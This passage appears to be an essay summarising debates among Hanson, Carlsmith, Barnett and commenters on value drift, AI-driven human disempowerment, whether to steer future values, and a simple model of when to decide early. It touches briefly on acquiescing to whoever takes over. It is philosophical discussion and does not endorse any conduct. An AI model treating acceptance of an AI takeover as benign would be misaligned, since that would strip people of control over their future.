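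A commenter on Millidge's essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* similarly argues that aristocrats were individuals who did not all share an interest in keeping their class on top. According to the commenter, many profited from industry and over time came to care more about other people's welfare than about their class's dominance. Another reader asked whether the commenter was surrendering in advance to whoever takes over, and if so, "can I have all your stuff?" The reader added that if changing one's values to suit the winner makes any outcome good, one might as well become happy with anything.

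The joke points to a real difficulty for Barnett, since people can't use the values that result from drift to judge whether it is a loss. His comparison with farming has the same problem. He thinks the agricultural revolution was good overall despite the enormous harm it caused, and he suspects the transition to AI will be less calamitous. But the people who judge farming this way are descendants of farmers. Hunter-gatherers who valued equality and free movement might have disagreed, even if they had known about the medicine and music that came later.

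### If human values would drift too, why not steer?

Human values have changed dramatically, which Hanson attributes mainly to competition, chance and economic change, with little help from reasoning. Carlsmith partly accepts this account but suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by modern values if they thought them over. If Hanson is right, and people's descendants would eventually create a world that is worthless by present standards even without AI, then someone who wants the future to have value has a reason to steer human values as well as AI, but no reason to worry less about AI.

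Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the Greeks failed to make us more like them. Carlsmith replies that this is a poor test, because almost everyone is glad to have their own values. If people today accidentally created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, those beings would be glad that nobody had prevented their creation. The better test is whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection, would be glad that they hadn't controlled our values.

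One traditional answer is that the ancient Greeks would accept our values after full reflection. On this view, if someone showed Aristotle why slavery is wrong, he would agree, so preventing abolition would have defeated his own deeper aims. Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he denies that reason had much to do with the change in values. If the Greeks would still be appalled after full reflection, following their example means accepting a future that would appal us.

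Influencing which people come to exist isn't necessarily brainwashing. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. Someone diverts it to another button, which creates Bill, who believes in moral duties. Nobody has altered Sally's mind, because she never existed. Carlsmith admits that brainwashing is a much more serious worry with today's AI training, because developers don't create each mind from scratch. Barnett's example of an engineered child raises the same issue.

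Carlsmith also wants any steering of future values to leave room for moral progress that people would endorse on reflection, rather than fix today's particular opinions in place. Even so, controlling the values of everyone who comes later seems to him uncomfortably like playing God or acting like Stalin, and he thinks work on AI alignment should prompt the same unease.

Fear of drift can also make people decide too early. In *A model of value drift*, decisions pass from earlier agents to later ones who know more but may care about different things. Some early agents expect the others to leave too much to the future, so they decide at once and give up the knowledge later agents would have gained. Suppose each generation of waiting adds 20% of the original value through better knowledge, while the fit between the current generation's values and the founders' falls by 10% each generation. After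 four generations, the decision is worth about 1.18 times as much to the founders as an immediate one (1.8 × 0.66). If the fit falls by 20% per generation, waiting even once lowers the value to 0.96 (1.2 × 0.8), so the founders should decide now. AI that speeds up drift more than learning would therefore push people towards making permanent decisions early, with less knowledge.

A government could pay the early agents to wait and tax the later ones, who benefit from a better decision. But that usually means the early generations consume more and leave the debt to people who had no say in it.

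Hanson would accept some drift because, according to the commenter on his talk with Grace, he fears that the natural way to prevent it is for humanity to become a quiet civilisation, one that still hasn't settled other stars in a billion years. His alternative, voluntary cooperation, resembles his argument for preferring law to shared values. *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, a recorded Foresight Institute session with Hanson, starts from the observation that values vary even within one person and are often hard to determine. Its summary recommends strategies of voluntary cooperation, which don't require anyone to know which values are right or to keep them from changing.

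The same commenter would wait before accepting either outcome. People may eventually learn to judge which directions of drift are desirable, and the commenter thinks that is worth more than ten years out of a billion. A pause could stifle the future if people never learn this, but they could end it after a million years and still have nearly all of the billion left. This assumes that whoever enforces the pause would be willing to end it, and that people could remove them if they weren't.
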